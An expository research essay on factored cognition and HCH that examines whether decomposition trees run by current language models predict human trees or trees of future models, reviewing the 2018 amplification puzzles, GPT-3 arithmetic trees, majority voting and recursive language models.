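# Do decomposition trees run by today's language models predict human HCH or trees of future models?

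## What are HCH and model-run trees, and what is predicted from what?

Factored cognition is an approach to hard questions in which many workers each handle a small piece and nobody needs to understand the whole. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, took it up because people train AI systems partly by judging their answers, and some answers are too hard for any person to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples. If people could judge such answers piece by piece, with help on each piece, they might be able to supervise harder work than they could alone.

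*Factored Cognition*, a guide by Ought, a non-profit that ran some of the early experiments, uses "recipe" to mean a program that describes how to break down a task. A recipe doesn't specify who does the work. The theory was written with people in mind, but many recent experiments use language models, and anyone who hopes to supervise powerful AI this way will have to use models that nobody has built yet. So it matters how far a result with one kind of worker carries over to another.

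### A question split two levels deep

Suppose a family of four wants to know whether the train or the car is cheaper for a weekend visit. In a decomposition tree, the worker who receives this question asks one worker what the train costs and another what driving costs. The train worker asks for the adult and child return fares. The driving worker asks for the length of the round trip, the running cost per kilometre and the price of parking. Five more workers each look up one of these figures and send it back. The train worker adds two adult fares at £30 and two child fares at £15 to get £90. The driving worker multiplies 400 km by 15p and adds £15 for parking to get £75. The worker at the top compares the two totals and answers "drive".

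Each worker's task is a node, and this tree has eight. Five of them are leaves, meaning the worker answered without splitting the question further. A worker can be a person, a call to a language model or an ordinary program.

Now suppose the family owns a railcard that takes a third off every fare. The top worker knows this but leaves it out of the subquestion. The true train cost is £60, so the answer should have been "train", but nobody below the top did anything wrong. This is a handoff loss, which happens when one worker leaves out of a message information that a later worker needs.

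Real tasks are more complicated than adding up fares. Christiano and colleagues sketch a tree for comparing two designs for a city's transit system. The tree splits the comparison into usefulness, cost and risks. It then splits cost into construction, maintenance and non-financial costs, and splits construction into finding comparable projects and working out how this one differs. Combining the answers takes value judgments, such as how much risk the city should accept, as well as addition.

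Amplification uses one layer of such a tree to get more out of a model. Christiano and colleagues write Amplify^H(X) for a human expert H working with several copies of a model X. H picks a subquestion, X answers it, H picks the next, and after a fixed number of rounds H composes the final answer. The researchers then train X to produce the combined system's answers directly, and H starts again with the improved copies. If all goes well, many rounds of this leave a model that approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H, although no such team ever sat down to work. (In their own experiments a hand-written algorithm took H's place.)

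### HCH, with and without a clock

Christiano had already described that imaginary team in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first posted in January 2016. In it, he imagined a person called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had that same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano called this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". He thought it was the best way he knew to define "a human's enlightened judgment", but acknowledged that it had many problems.

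Let H(Q, M) be Hugh's answer to Q when he has machine M. HCH is then a machine M for which M(Q) = H(Q, M) for every question Q, and more than one machine can meet this condition. If Hugh passes every question to the machine unchanged, the condition reduces to M(Q) = M(Q), which every machine satisfies, and no one ever works on the question. In the comments under the post, paulfchristiano conceded that a complete description of Hugh does not determine HCH's answers unless the chain of questions is guaranteed to end. This problem does not arise if Hugh answers the questions he can and otherwise asks the machine only simpler ones.

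The definition puts no limit on how long Hugh may think. Rafael Harth, a commenter on the post, proposed reading HCH as a family of schemes with two settings, the human h and the time t that each human gets. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* also limits time, giving each worker 15 minutes. It allows the whole tree at most n calls to workers, and HCH is the limiting case where n has no bound. The time limit matters because with unlimited time one Hugh could do everything himself, and we would learn nothing about decomposition from the tree.

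Another commenter asked how much a tree could do if it were ten levels deep and each person had one day and could ask ten questions. paulfchristiano guessed that it might get from no calculus to general relativity, at least if workers could pass along pointers, which are labels that stand for data too large to read. He added that most people were less optimistic. Counting the top worker as the first level, such a tree has about 1.1 billion workers and uses some three million person-years of thought, so nobody will test the guess by running it.

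HCH is hard to run with people for reasons other than size. It needs identical copies of one person, and each copy must pause while the copies below it work, which Harth describes as freezing time. Real people keep thinking while they wait, and if the clock keeps running, the whole tree has to finish within the top worker's fifteen minutes. Ought lists three ways around this. The first is to pause the clock, which gives the waiting worker extra time to think. The second is to pause it and have a new person finish the node, working only from the first person's notes. The third is to have the worker write a simple program in advance for combining the answers, but then the worker can't change course once they arrive. Ought preferred to bring in a new person. That option splits one person's work among different people, so even a well-run tree of people still differs from HCH.

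### Three trees and two inferences

That leaves three trees that someone could in principle run. A model-run tree calls a current language model at each node. A human tree is a finite tree of people with limited time and context, and it is the closest to HCH that could be run. A future-model tree has the same structure but uses models stronger than any yet tested.

Experimenters mostly observe trees run by today's models and want to learn about human HCH and trees of future models. Going from a model-run tree to a human tree changes the kind of worker, and going on to HCH itself takes a further step because HCH assumes copies and frozen clocks. Going from a model-run tree to a future-model tree changes the worker's strength but keeps its kind roughly the same. We therefore have no reason to expect one result to be equally good evidence for both.

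The original post on HCH describes something that resembles a model-run tree. For a prediction algorithm P, paulfchristiano defines HCHᴾ as P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting HCHᴾ. He warns that HCHᴾ differs from P's prediction of HCH, and that its definition keeps it from being more capable than P. Most model-run trees are even less like HCH, because researchers ask the model for a correct answer rather than what a particular person with fifteen minutes would have written. If the model answers better than that person would, the tree gives better answers but predicts the human tree less accurately.

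Earlier work made the opposite substitution, using people in place of models. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, is mainly about debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Machine learning was then too primitive for debates in natural language, so they proposed that people play the machines. They compared this to the "Wizard of Oz" technique in human-computer interaction research, in which a hidden person plays the computer, except that everyone in the debates would know the machines were played by people. They also pointed to Ought, where teams of people imitated amplification by splitting up questions and combining the answers.

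Irving and Askell noticed that using people as stand-ins for machines could give misleading results. In their prototype game, two people argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, in front of a judge who could not see it. A judge could spoil the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to list details of the picture. The honest player might then win only because people find it hard to invent details quickly, an advantage that would vanish if a machine did the lying. Similarly, when models stand in for people, a model-run tree may succeed or fail because of something peculiar to models.

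Researchers switched to models mostly because people are slow and expensive. A tree four levels deep with five subquestions per worker has 156 workers. If each spends fifteen minutes, a single answer takes 39 hours of work, and a test with a hundred questions takes 3,900 hours, or about two years of one person's full-time work. Andreas Stuhlmüller, Ought's chief executive, described its early experiments as small in scale, with participants who already knew the research background. Such participants may well split questions differently from people hired for an afternoon.

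Someone who has worked on a question inside a tree also can't forget it and start fresh for the comparison without a tree. Ought notes that nobody can save a person's state of mind and restart from it several times. A model call begins from the text it receives, so a researcher can rerun one node a hundred times and change one word of the message. Once OpenAI's language model GPT-3 was available, EleutherAI, an open research group, built trees of GPT-3 calls to get preliminary evidence on whether factored cognition was viable "in real world models". Because that aim concerns models, drawing conclusions about people from the outcome requires the extra inference.

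### What a tree result might be evidence for

Reports that a tree "works" can mean several things, and people most often confuse accuracy with tree gain. Tree gain is the tree's accuracy minus the accuracy of a baseline that uses the same worker at a matched budget, meaning the same total computation or working time. The baseline for models is a single call to the same model with the whole question, and for people it is one person working alone. If eight people spend fifteen minutes each on the family's trip, the fair comparison is one person with two hours. To match eight model calls, the baseline needs room for a longer chain of reasoning, or several attempts and a way to choose among them. Otherwise the experimenter can't tell whether an improvement came from splitting the question or from the extra computation or time.

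Christiano and colleagues say that collaboration between copies of a model in amplification need not be efficient, because any improvement over a single copy gives the model something to learn from. A tree could therefore be useful for training even if it has no tree gain at a matched budget. The right standard depends on the tree's purpose.

With that in hand, a success by a model-run tree could support four different claims about another tree.

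The least demanding claim is that the task can be decomposed into pieces small enough for a limited worker. One good example can establish this, provided the workers at the leaves really did only their own small piece, because a person can read the decomposition and try it. A failed tree is much weaker evidence against the claim. Ought points out that a tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, so the failure may just mean that the workers did not find the right way to split the question. Likewise, if a researcher wrote the decomposition in advance, its success doesn't show that workers would have found it on their own.

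Predicting how accurate another tree would be requires measuring the new workers on the actual subquestions, because small differences between workers can grow on the way up the tree. In the example of the family's trip, suppose for simplicity that the answer is right only if all eight nodes are right and that errors are independent. Workers who are right 99% of the time then produce a correct final answer about 92% of the time, and workers who are right 95% of the time do so about 66% of the time, so a gap of four points at each node becomes a gap of 26 points at the top. Real trees are less sensitive to errors if workers catch each other's mistakes, but then the forecast also requires an estimate of how often the new workers would catch them.

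Tree gain is harder to predict from one worker to another, because it is the difference between the worker's score in a tree and its score in a single call, and both change with the worker. For example, if one model scores 50% in a single call and 70% in a tree, and a stronger model scores 90% and 92%, the stronger model does better in a tree but gains only 2 points rather than 20. Predicting the gain for people or future models therefore also requires an estimate of how well they do without a tree, which can't be obtained from tree results alone.

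Last, one might want to predict where another tree would fail. Two trees with the same accuracy can go wrong at different nodes, so overall scores aren't enough to predict this. In the family's tree, a tired person might add up the fares wrongly, while a model might give last year's fare, and either might forget the railcard. To tell these errors apart, someone has to give both kinds of worker the same questions, record every message, and trace each wrong answer back to a bad split, a bad leaf or a handoff loss. This is probably the most important claim for supervision, because people were put in the tree so that its answers would reflect their judgment, and the answers can stop doing so while the average score stays the same.

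## What did the 2018 amplification experiments show?

The first amplification experiments involved neither people nor language models. Christiano and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to solve a problem from only a procedure for splitting it up, without being given any solutions. They chose puzzles that an ordinary program can solve, kept the solutions from the network during training, and used them to check its answers. Christiano and Amodei announced the work in OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), where they wrote that the puzzles have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know".

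Christiano and Amodei write that they had not yet used an actual human, because that would introduce complications. This is easy to miss because the post mentions it only after describing the method as beginning with demonstrations from humans.

### The decomposer, its imitator and the learner

The researchers replaced H, the human expert in the theory, with a hand-written program that contained the rules for splitting each kind of question and combining the answers. X, the learner, was a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A second Transformer, H′, learned to imitate H. Both networks started with no training, so X's first answers were random. Most of the puzzles used a vocabulary of only 10 to 30 symbols.

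Each puzzle has a context, such as a table with 64 entries, and a question about it. X reads the whole context, but H and H′ never see all of it and can learn about it only by asking questions. H immediately receives the correct answer when it asks one of a few very simple "primitive questions", such as a request for one entry of the table. Its other subquestions go to X.

Four processes ran at the same time throughout training:

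1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. The system saves a transcript of every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′ trains on these transcripts and learns to predict which subquestions and which final answer H would choose.
3. H′ takes over H's role on a much larger sample of questions, again with X answering the subquestions. The system saves each question together with its final answer.
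4. X trains on the saved questions and answers, so that it learns to give the answer directly, without any splitting.

H′ reduces the work H has to do, which matters little when H is a program but would matter a lot if H were a person. H′ also has to keep training until the end, because the subanswers it works with change as X improves, and old transcripts become a poor guide to what H would do with the new subanswers.

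At first, X gives H nonsense answers, but H can answer the easiest questions from primitive answers alone, and X learns to copy H's answers. H can then use X to answer questions one step harder, and X learns to answer those too. Throughout, X is trained to imitate the combined system of H and X, which is slightly better than X alone.

Training never ran a complete tree, only one splitting step at a time with copies of X beneath it. After training, the researchers no longer needed the splits. The finished X answers in one go, possibly by a method quite unlike the one in H's rules. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) helps explain how a network of fixed size can do this. It proves that a Transformer can follow a chain of k lookups, which seems to need k separate steps, with only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers. Seven layers are enough for 63 lookups, and X had nine. The proof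 concerns a related task and shows only that suitable weights exist, so X may have worked differently. H's splits show how X's training answers were produced, but not necessarily how the trained X reaches an answer.

### Five puzzles

All five puzzles have exact answers, and for each one the researchers could write down a correct way to split any question. The last column gives the number of times the training process consulted H.

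| Puzzle | Question | What H can look up | How H splits the question | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k rounds of a fixed reshuffle? | Where one round takes any item | Two journeys of half the length, plus one round if k is odd | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable, given a list that defines each one as a number or as a function of two earlier variables? | A variable's definition; the function's value for two given inputs | Find the values of both inputs, then look up the function | 6,000 |
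| Wildcard search | What is the total of a function over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern such as `0**1*0`? | The function's value for one string | Put 0 in the first gap, then 1, and add the two totals | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the cluster of linked points that contains x? | A random neighbour of x; whether two points are connected; x's own label, if it has one | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for that point's label | 20,000 |
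| Shortest path | How many one-way links lead from x to y by the shortest route? | A random neighbour of x; whether a link runs from x to y | Find the first point on the route, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |

The shortest path task shows how carefully a decomposition can be designed. To find the first point on the route from x to y, H asks X for a suggestion, then gets a second candidate, which is either another suggestion from X or a random neighbour of x. H checks that each candidate is next to x and discards any that isn't, which catches one kind of mistake immediately. If both pass, H asks X for their distances to y and keeps the closer one. The procedure therefore tries possible routes even before X has learned anything. If the answers H receives contradict each other, H can return a question mark instead of guessing.

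### The thirteenth power of a permutation

Permutation powering is the easiest of the five tasks to follow by hand. Suppose 64 people sit in numbered chairs, and a chart lists where the person in each chair must move each time a bell rings. The chart never sends two people to the same chair. The task is to work out where, for example, the person in chair 5 will be after 13 bells.

If σ(x) is the chair that the chart gives for chair x, the question asks for σ¹³(5). H has two rules, one for even and one for odd numbers of bells:

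σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)) and σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x))).

Since 13 is twice 6 plus 1, H first asks X where chair 5 leads after six bells. Say X answers 22. H then asks where chair 22 leads after six bells, and X answers 51. Finally, H looks up chair 51 in the chart, finds 9, and returns it as the answer to the whole question.

Without a trained X, other copies of H have to do the work. The two six-bell questions split into four three-bell questions, each of which takes three lookups in the chart. That makes 12 lookups, and the last step at the top brings the total to 13. Following the chart 13 times without a tree takes the same number. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that running their splits directly, all the way down, is not efficient for any of the five puzzles. Training reduces the work. Once X can answer six-bell questions in a single call, H needs only two calls to X and one lookup. After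 X has trained on enough of these answers, it can handle 13 bells in a single call.

For this to work, X must practise on the subquestions as well as on the questions that interest the researchers. If they had drawn the number of bells evenly from 2 to 63, about half the questions would have involved 32 or more bells, and only 3% would have involved two or three. X would hardly have practised the short journeys that the longer ones depend on. The researchers therefore picked one of five ranges (2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63) with equal probability, then picked a number within it. They could choose these ranges only because they knew in advance how H would split every question.

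### How the results compared with ordinary training

For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained networks on the same puzzles with the correct answers supplied. Amplification reached similar accuracy on all five and was at worst modestly slower. According to OpenAI's announcement, the researchers aimed to match ordinary supervised training while using less information, and did not expect to beat it.

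Amplification took about twice as much computation per question, because producing the training answers took roughly as much computation as training on them. Each answer required calling X and H′ three to ten times, and X then trained on that answer about ten times.

Amplification needed far less help from the expert, though. Supervised training used tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times, depending on the puzzle. X still trained on a huge number of examples, but the system generated them. This difference might matter when the expert is a person. If each consultation took five minutes, 24,000 would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work. At the same rate, ten million correct answers would take more than 400 years, even if the expert were able to give them.

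Christiano and colleagues conclude that learning to split a task can be much easier than learning to do it. They expect this to hold for realistic tasks, because splitting a question with X's help is easier than answering it without X. They also expect realistic tasks to require many more consultations, since imitating a person might take a high-quality language model as H′.

It is less clear that the ratio would stay anywhere near a thousand to one. In the puzzles, H follows a rule that fits on one line, or on half a page for shortest path. Someone who splits up a question about economic policy has to decide which considerations matter, and that may take most of the expertise needed to answer it.

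None of these figures measures how much a worker gains from using a tree, because the baseline was a network trained in a different way rather than the same worker without a tree. Christiano and colleagues found that X together with H′ was always more accurate than X alone on questions of the same difficulty. But the combination made several calls for every one that X made alone, and X was bound to lag behind because it was learning to imitate the combination.

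### Why errors didn't pile up

X's mistakes did little damage in these experiments, although training a system on its own answers could easily go wrong because its mistakes enter the material it learns from next. Christiano and colleagues sorted the permutation questions by depth, the number of levels of splitting a question requires. The combination of X and H′ at one depth was only slightly less accurate than X alone at the depth below. A small drop is expected, since the combination needs several correct answers from the level below to get one answer right.

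A rough calculation suggests how reliable X must have been. Suppose H′ makes no mistakes and X fails to reproduce the answer it was trained on with probability δ, independently each time. In this puzzle a wrong chair halfway through leads to a wrong chair at the end, barring a lucky second mistake. Questions about two or three bells need no help from X, so X gets them right with probability 1 − δ. At each further depth, two answers from the level below must be right and X must then learn the result, which makes the accuracy at depth d equal to

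(1 − δ)^(2ᵈ − 1).

The longest journeys are at depth 5, where the exponent is 31. X gets 97% of them right if δ is 0.1%, but only 73% if δ is 1%. A network can plausibly reach the lower error rate when every answer is one of 64 items and follows exactly from a table. It would be surprising if a network reproduced a person's judgment about a transit system that consistently.

To generate new training answers, the researchers used a version of X averaged over its last 1,000 training batches instead of the latest version, because early experiments suggested that this made training more stable.

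Later experiments show what happens when a model is no longer given correct answers. Zhang and Parkes (2023), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, built a similar loop around addition. They taught an existing language model with 582 million parameters both to state a sum directly and to shorten a sum by one digit, as children do on paper. A script supplied correct examples of up to six digits. The model then shortened longer sums, answered what remained, and trained on the results to answer the longer sums directly.

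This worked for 22 rounds even though the model no longer received any correct answers. Zhang and Parkes needed strict checks to get that far. The model answered each new sum five times, after one to five rounds of shortening, and kept the majority answer. It also discarded any sum where a + b and b + a gave different answers. The loop still broke down at 29 digits because errors had accumulated in the training data, which Zhang and Parkes call "error avalanching". The final model added 30-digit numbers correctly 88% of the time and failed on every sum of 35 digits or more.

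In the 2018 experiments, H could consult the correct table at any point in training, so the easiest answers, at the bottom of the tree, stayed right and the harder answers built on them kept being corrected. The addition model, by contrast, had to rely on what it had learned earlier even for the smallest steps.

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) used no decomposer in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They trained networks of 14 million parameters on small problems with correct answers, let them answer slightly larger ones, and trained them on those answers. Networks that had learned to add 16-digit numbers, written with the last digit first, went on to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly without any checks on their answers. The same method failed on multiplication and mazes as errors accumulated, until the researchers filtered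 the answers by length and by majority vote.

So a network can sometimes learn from a moving target without any splitting, which makes it harder to tell how much of X's progress came from H. Christiano and colleagues also started with small puzzles and raised the size in steps from 8 towards 64, moving up each time X reproduced at least 85% of its training answers. X needed H to begin learning, because it was never given a worked solution to a puzzle of any size. But once it could solve small puzzles, it may have applied some of what it had learned to larger ones without help. Switching H′ off partway through and letting X continue training on its own answers would test this.

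### What the researchers had to supply

Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks". Their program split every question correctly because they had worked out the rules beforehand. In OpenAI's announcement, Christiano and Amodei write that a person doing this instead would have to be able to recognise clear smaller parts in any piece of the task and carry out the smallest pieces alone. Their example is defending a computer network. A person might split this into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers and ways the two could interact. One of the smallest pieces might be deciding whether a single line of a log file looks suspicious.

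Nobody tested whether people can decompose tasks reliably, and this is still in doubt. *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values* (2025) describes human decomposition as hard to scale to complex tasks and gives this as a reason to look for other methods.

Assuming that primitive questions are answered correctly is just as big an assumption. In the puzzles, these questions were lookups that could not fail, but a person judging whether a line in a log file looks suspicious will sometimes be wrong.

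Handoff losses had almost no chance to occur either, and none of the five puzzles allowed a mistake like the forgotten railcard. A worker asked "Where does chair 22 lead after six bells?" needs only the question and the chart, and every copy of X had the whole chart. In HCH, a worker knows only what the question contains and what a person would know anyway.

Choosing practice questions would also be harder outside the puzzles. The researchers knew H's rules, so they could make sure that X practised every subquestion. For a real task, a designer would start with the questions people care about and then have to anticipate all the subquestions a person might ask while answering them.

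The 2018 results provide very little evidence about how accurate a human tree would be. They are more relevant to whether a model can be trained to imitate HCH. In permutation powering, a tree that follows H's rules always gives the correct answer, so X's high accuracy also shows that X learned to answer as that tree would, even though the tree never ran. If this carried over to people, a model could approximate HCH without anyone having to run the full human tree. But if H were a person, the tree's answers could be wrong, and a model that imitated them perfectly would make the same mistakes.

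The results are somewhat more useful for predicting trees of future models, since they suggest that repeated rounds of amplification can be stable. But X and H′ were too small and specialised for us to infer how a general language model would split a question or how it would fail.

### Repeating the experiment

Other researchers can run the original code. *Usable implementation of IDA available*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links to the program that Christiano published and to a version that William Saunders and then the post's author modified to run with almost no setup. (IDA stands for "iterated distillation and amplification", another name for the method.) But nobody seems to have published an independent run of all five puzzles at full scale. Zhang and Parkes's addition experiments and EleutherAI's later trees of GPT-3 calls on nested arithmetic are related to the 2018 work but don't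 replicate it.

Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller (2019), in *Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, proposed further tests. One would have applied the method to high-school mathematics to see whether learning to split problems gives better results than supervised learning, whereas the 2018 experiments aimed only to match supervised learning. Another would have used the method to train networks to interpret computer programs. Repeating the original puzzles would not answer the questions behind these tests, because H's splits would again be correct by design.

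### The argument from human organisations

Christiano and colleagues had a separate reason to expect amplification to work on real tasks. The method depends on a person being able to coordinate several copies of X so that together they do better than one copy. Christiano and colleagues compare this to managing a team, and note that organisations often do far better than any individual could.

They also argue that copies of X should be easier to manage than employees. The copies can work one after another, so the task doesn't have to divide into parallel jobs. Their training gives them no aim other than answering the question, so the person in charge doesn't have to deal with office politics or conflicting interests. The team also doesn't need to be efficient.

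This is an argument by analogy, and the experiments didn't test it. X and H′ never worked as an organisation on a real task, and the researchers didn't compare any actual organisation with an individual. The analogy also leaves out much of what makes organisations effective. Employees spend years learning their jobs, remember earlier meetings and can ask colleagues what they meant. They also know different things. A worker in a human tree has perhaps fifteen minutes and a short message, and in HCH all the workers are the same person. Other researchers dispute how much the success of organisations tells us about workers under those conditions. Settling this would require testing how well people work under the same restrictions.

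## What have trees of language-model calls shown, and do small trees predict larger ones?

HCH can go as deep as a question requires, but every tree that researchers have run is shallow. So we should first ask whether results carry over from small trees to larger ones run by the same worker, and then whether they carry over from models to people. We also need to know how the splits were chosen in each study. In the 2018 experiments, a hand-written program chose them.

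### GPT-3 at one, two and three levels

EleutherAI began with nested arithmetic expressions such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9, which must be solved from the innermost bracket outwards. GPT-3 either gave the answer at once or rewrote the expression after each operation until only a number was left. In both cases the prompt contained ten worked examples. The depth of an expression is the number of operations that must be done one after another.

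In a second task, each value of a function h depended on two values of a function g, and each value of g depended on two values of a function f. One call to GPT-3 listed the values needed, further calls worked them out, and another call combined them.

| Depth | Nested sums, in steps | Nested sums, direct | Branched functions, split up | Branched functions, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.35% | 15.4% | 22.0% | 2.8% |
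| 2 | 39.45% | 4.4% | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 17.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.0% |

Only the branched functions used a tree. For the nested sums, a single call wrote out all the steps and could see everything it had written so far, which is now usually called chain-of-thought prompting. EleutherAI also tested whether GPT-3 did better only because longer answers allow more computation. Padding the direct version with spaces to the same length made it slightly less accurate, so the written steps must have helped.

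GPT-3 wrote the splits in both tasks, but the tasks left little choice about how to split them. Brackets and function definitions determine which parts have to be worked out first, and EleutherAI's examples showed how to identify those parts.

A simple way to predict a deeper result from a shallow one is to assume the same success rate at every level. For nested sums, the success rate was 66.35% at depth 1, which predicts 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. The actual results were 39% and 17%, so the steps must have become harder as the sums grew.

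Much of the extra difficulty seems to have come from formatting. The share of malformed answers, with unbalanced brackets or the wrong number of steps, rose from 4.5% at depth 1 to 46% at depth 3. If we assume that all of these were wrong and set them aside, GPT-3 got 69%, 53% and 32% of the remaining sums right at depths 1, 2 and 3. A constant rate would predict similar figures at depths 2 and 3, 48% and 34%. This is only a rough check, since the sums GPT-3 formatted properly may also have been the easier ones.

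For the branched functions, a constant rate per level predicts 4.8% and 1.1%, again close to the results. This is surprising because the number of values to work out at least doubles with each level, so independent errors would have made accuracy fall faster. Some subquestions may have been identical, as in one of EleutherAI's examples, where h needs the same value of g twice.

I would not put much weight on the branched figures in any case, because the prompt that EleutherAI printed for combining answers contradicts itself. One of its worked examples states that f(5) = 5 and then calculates with 44, the correct value. A model that imitates this would learn to ignore the answers it receives from lower calls in the tree. If the experiment used the prompt as printed, bad examples may partly explain the low scores.

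EleutherAI also tried MathQA, a set of multiple-choice word problems with five options each. GPT-3 scored between 20.8% and 22.5%, with or without worked examples, while guessing would give 20%. EleutherAI suspected that the data were too noisy and that the worked solutions left out difficult steps, such as realising that distance is speed multiplied by time. Nothing in a word problem marks where to split it, so GPT-3 could no longer rely on the notation for that.

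### How errors compound, and how far voting helps

A task with ten steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time, succeeds as a whole only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. Suppose three workers now attempt every step independently and the majority wins. A step succeeds if at least two of them are right, which has probability

0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 97.2%.

The chance that all ten steps succeed is then about 75%. But if the three workers always make the same mistakes, the task still succeeds 35% of the time and uses three times as much compute.

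Real errors are likely to be partly shared. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this with a hidden state that changes every worker's error rate at once. For example, suppose that every worker fails on the same 5% of steps, and that independent mistakes on the other steps bring each worker's total error rate to 10%. Three votes per step then raise the whole task's success rate from 35% to 55%, and no number of votes can raise it above 60%.

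In the same model, a tree can lose information even when every message is accurate. If nine workers are each independently wrong 10% of the time and one supervisor counts all their votes, the majority is wrong about once in 1,100 cases. If three groups of three each report only their own majority verdict, the majority of those verdicts is wrong about once in 430. The groups can avoid this loss by reporting how many votes each side received.

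Workers also repair some of their mistakes, which this arithmetic leaves out. *MASIF* (2026) catalogues hidden failures in systems of several AI agents. In 20% of these failures, the agent that made the mistake corrected it almost immediately, and in another 14% it found a way around the problem.

### A million steps without a mistake

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) report the strongest positive result in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier work, models given the whole puzzle usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and failed beyond that.

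Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from OpenAI. The call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returned the next move and the new position. For each move, the system repeated the call until one answer was a set number of votes ahead of every other answer. It discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted, because these were more likely to be wrong.

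Suppose a single call is right with probability p, and make the pessimistic assumption that all wrong answers agree. The vote then picks the right answer with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

For p = 99.9%, a lead of two votes gives a 35% chance of completing the puzzle without an error, and a lead of three gives 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes. Meyerson and colleagues used a lead of three, and the system made every move correctly.

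In this case a small test did predict a much larger run. Before starting, the researchers measured errors on a sample of individual moves and used them to estimate how many votes they would need and what the run would cost. The forecast was possible because the error rate hardly changed as they added disks, since a move in a 20-disk puzzle is about as hard as a move in a small one. The steps in GPT-3's nested sums got harder as the sums grew, because each additional level gave the model a longer expression to copy and more brackets to keep in order.

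Different calls could still make the same mistake. In two runs over 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini never failed twice on the same move. But during the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than expected by chance, until the system discarded suspicious answers. Move 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues reproduce for that move, the model misread a list of disks in the same way, taking the bottom disk for the top one. The correct answer eventually won, but if most calls had misread the list, more votes would only have confirmed the mistake.

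*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) presents the result as an example of its theory, in which checks at every step keep errors from building up along a deep chain. It calls the match structural because the theory assumes sound checks, whereas a vote can pick the wrong answer.

People chose the decomposition and put the same strategy in every prompt. Each worker was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move had not moved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that leaves it alone. Meyerson and colleagues note that models often suggest this strategy themselves, but they supplied it to test execution separately from what they call insight. The calls also formed a chain rather than a branching tree. Each worker passed on the complete position, and none had to combine answers to different questions.

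In a smaller experiment, the model itself chose how to split the problems. GPT-4.1 mini divided a multiplication into two simpler problems and proposed a way to combine the results, other calls voted on the proposals, and the process repeated to a fixed depth of five. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones, more than a single agent did. But the system sampled several candidates at every decision, so the comparison didn't hold compute equal. Because the depth was fixed, the experiment tested the effect of adding votes rather than levels.

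### Letting the model choose the split

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) leave much more of the decomposition to the model. Their system stores a long text as a variable in a Python session. The top-level model sees the text's length and opening characters, and writes code to inspect the text, cut it up and send pieces to further model calls.

At depth 0 the model can write code but cannot call other models. At depth 1 it can make ordinary single calls. At depth 2 or more, the calls it makes have their own Python sessions and can split their pieces further. These depths are maximums, so the model may use fewer levels.

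The tasks were to answer questions about code (CodeQA), piece together facts from 1,000 documents (BrowseComp-Plus), classify nearly every entry in a long list and aggregate the results (OOLONG), and do something similar for pairs of entries (OOLONG-Pairs). All scores are out of 100.

| Model and task | Single call | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 66.0 | 58.0 |
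| GPT-5, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 65.5 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CodeQA | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 | 54.0 | 44.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 | 68.0 | 68.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 | 26.0 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 19.0 | 21.1 |

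Comparing the tree with a single call exaggerates the tree's contribution. In several rows, most of the improvement appears at depth 0, where a model can search the text with code but there is no tree. On BrowseComp-Plus, the documents don't fit into a single call.

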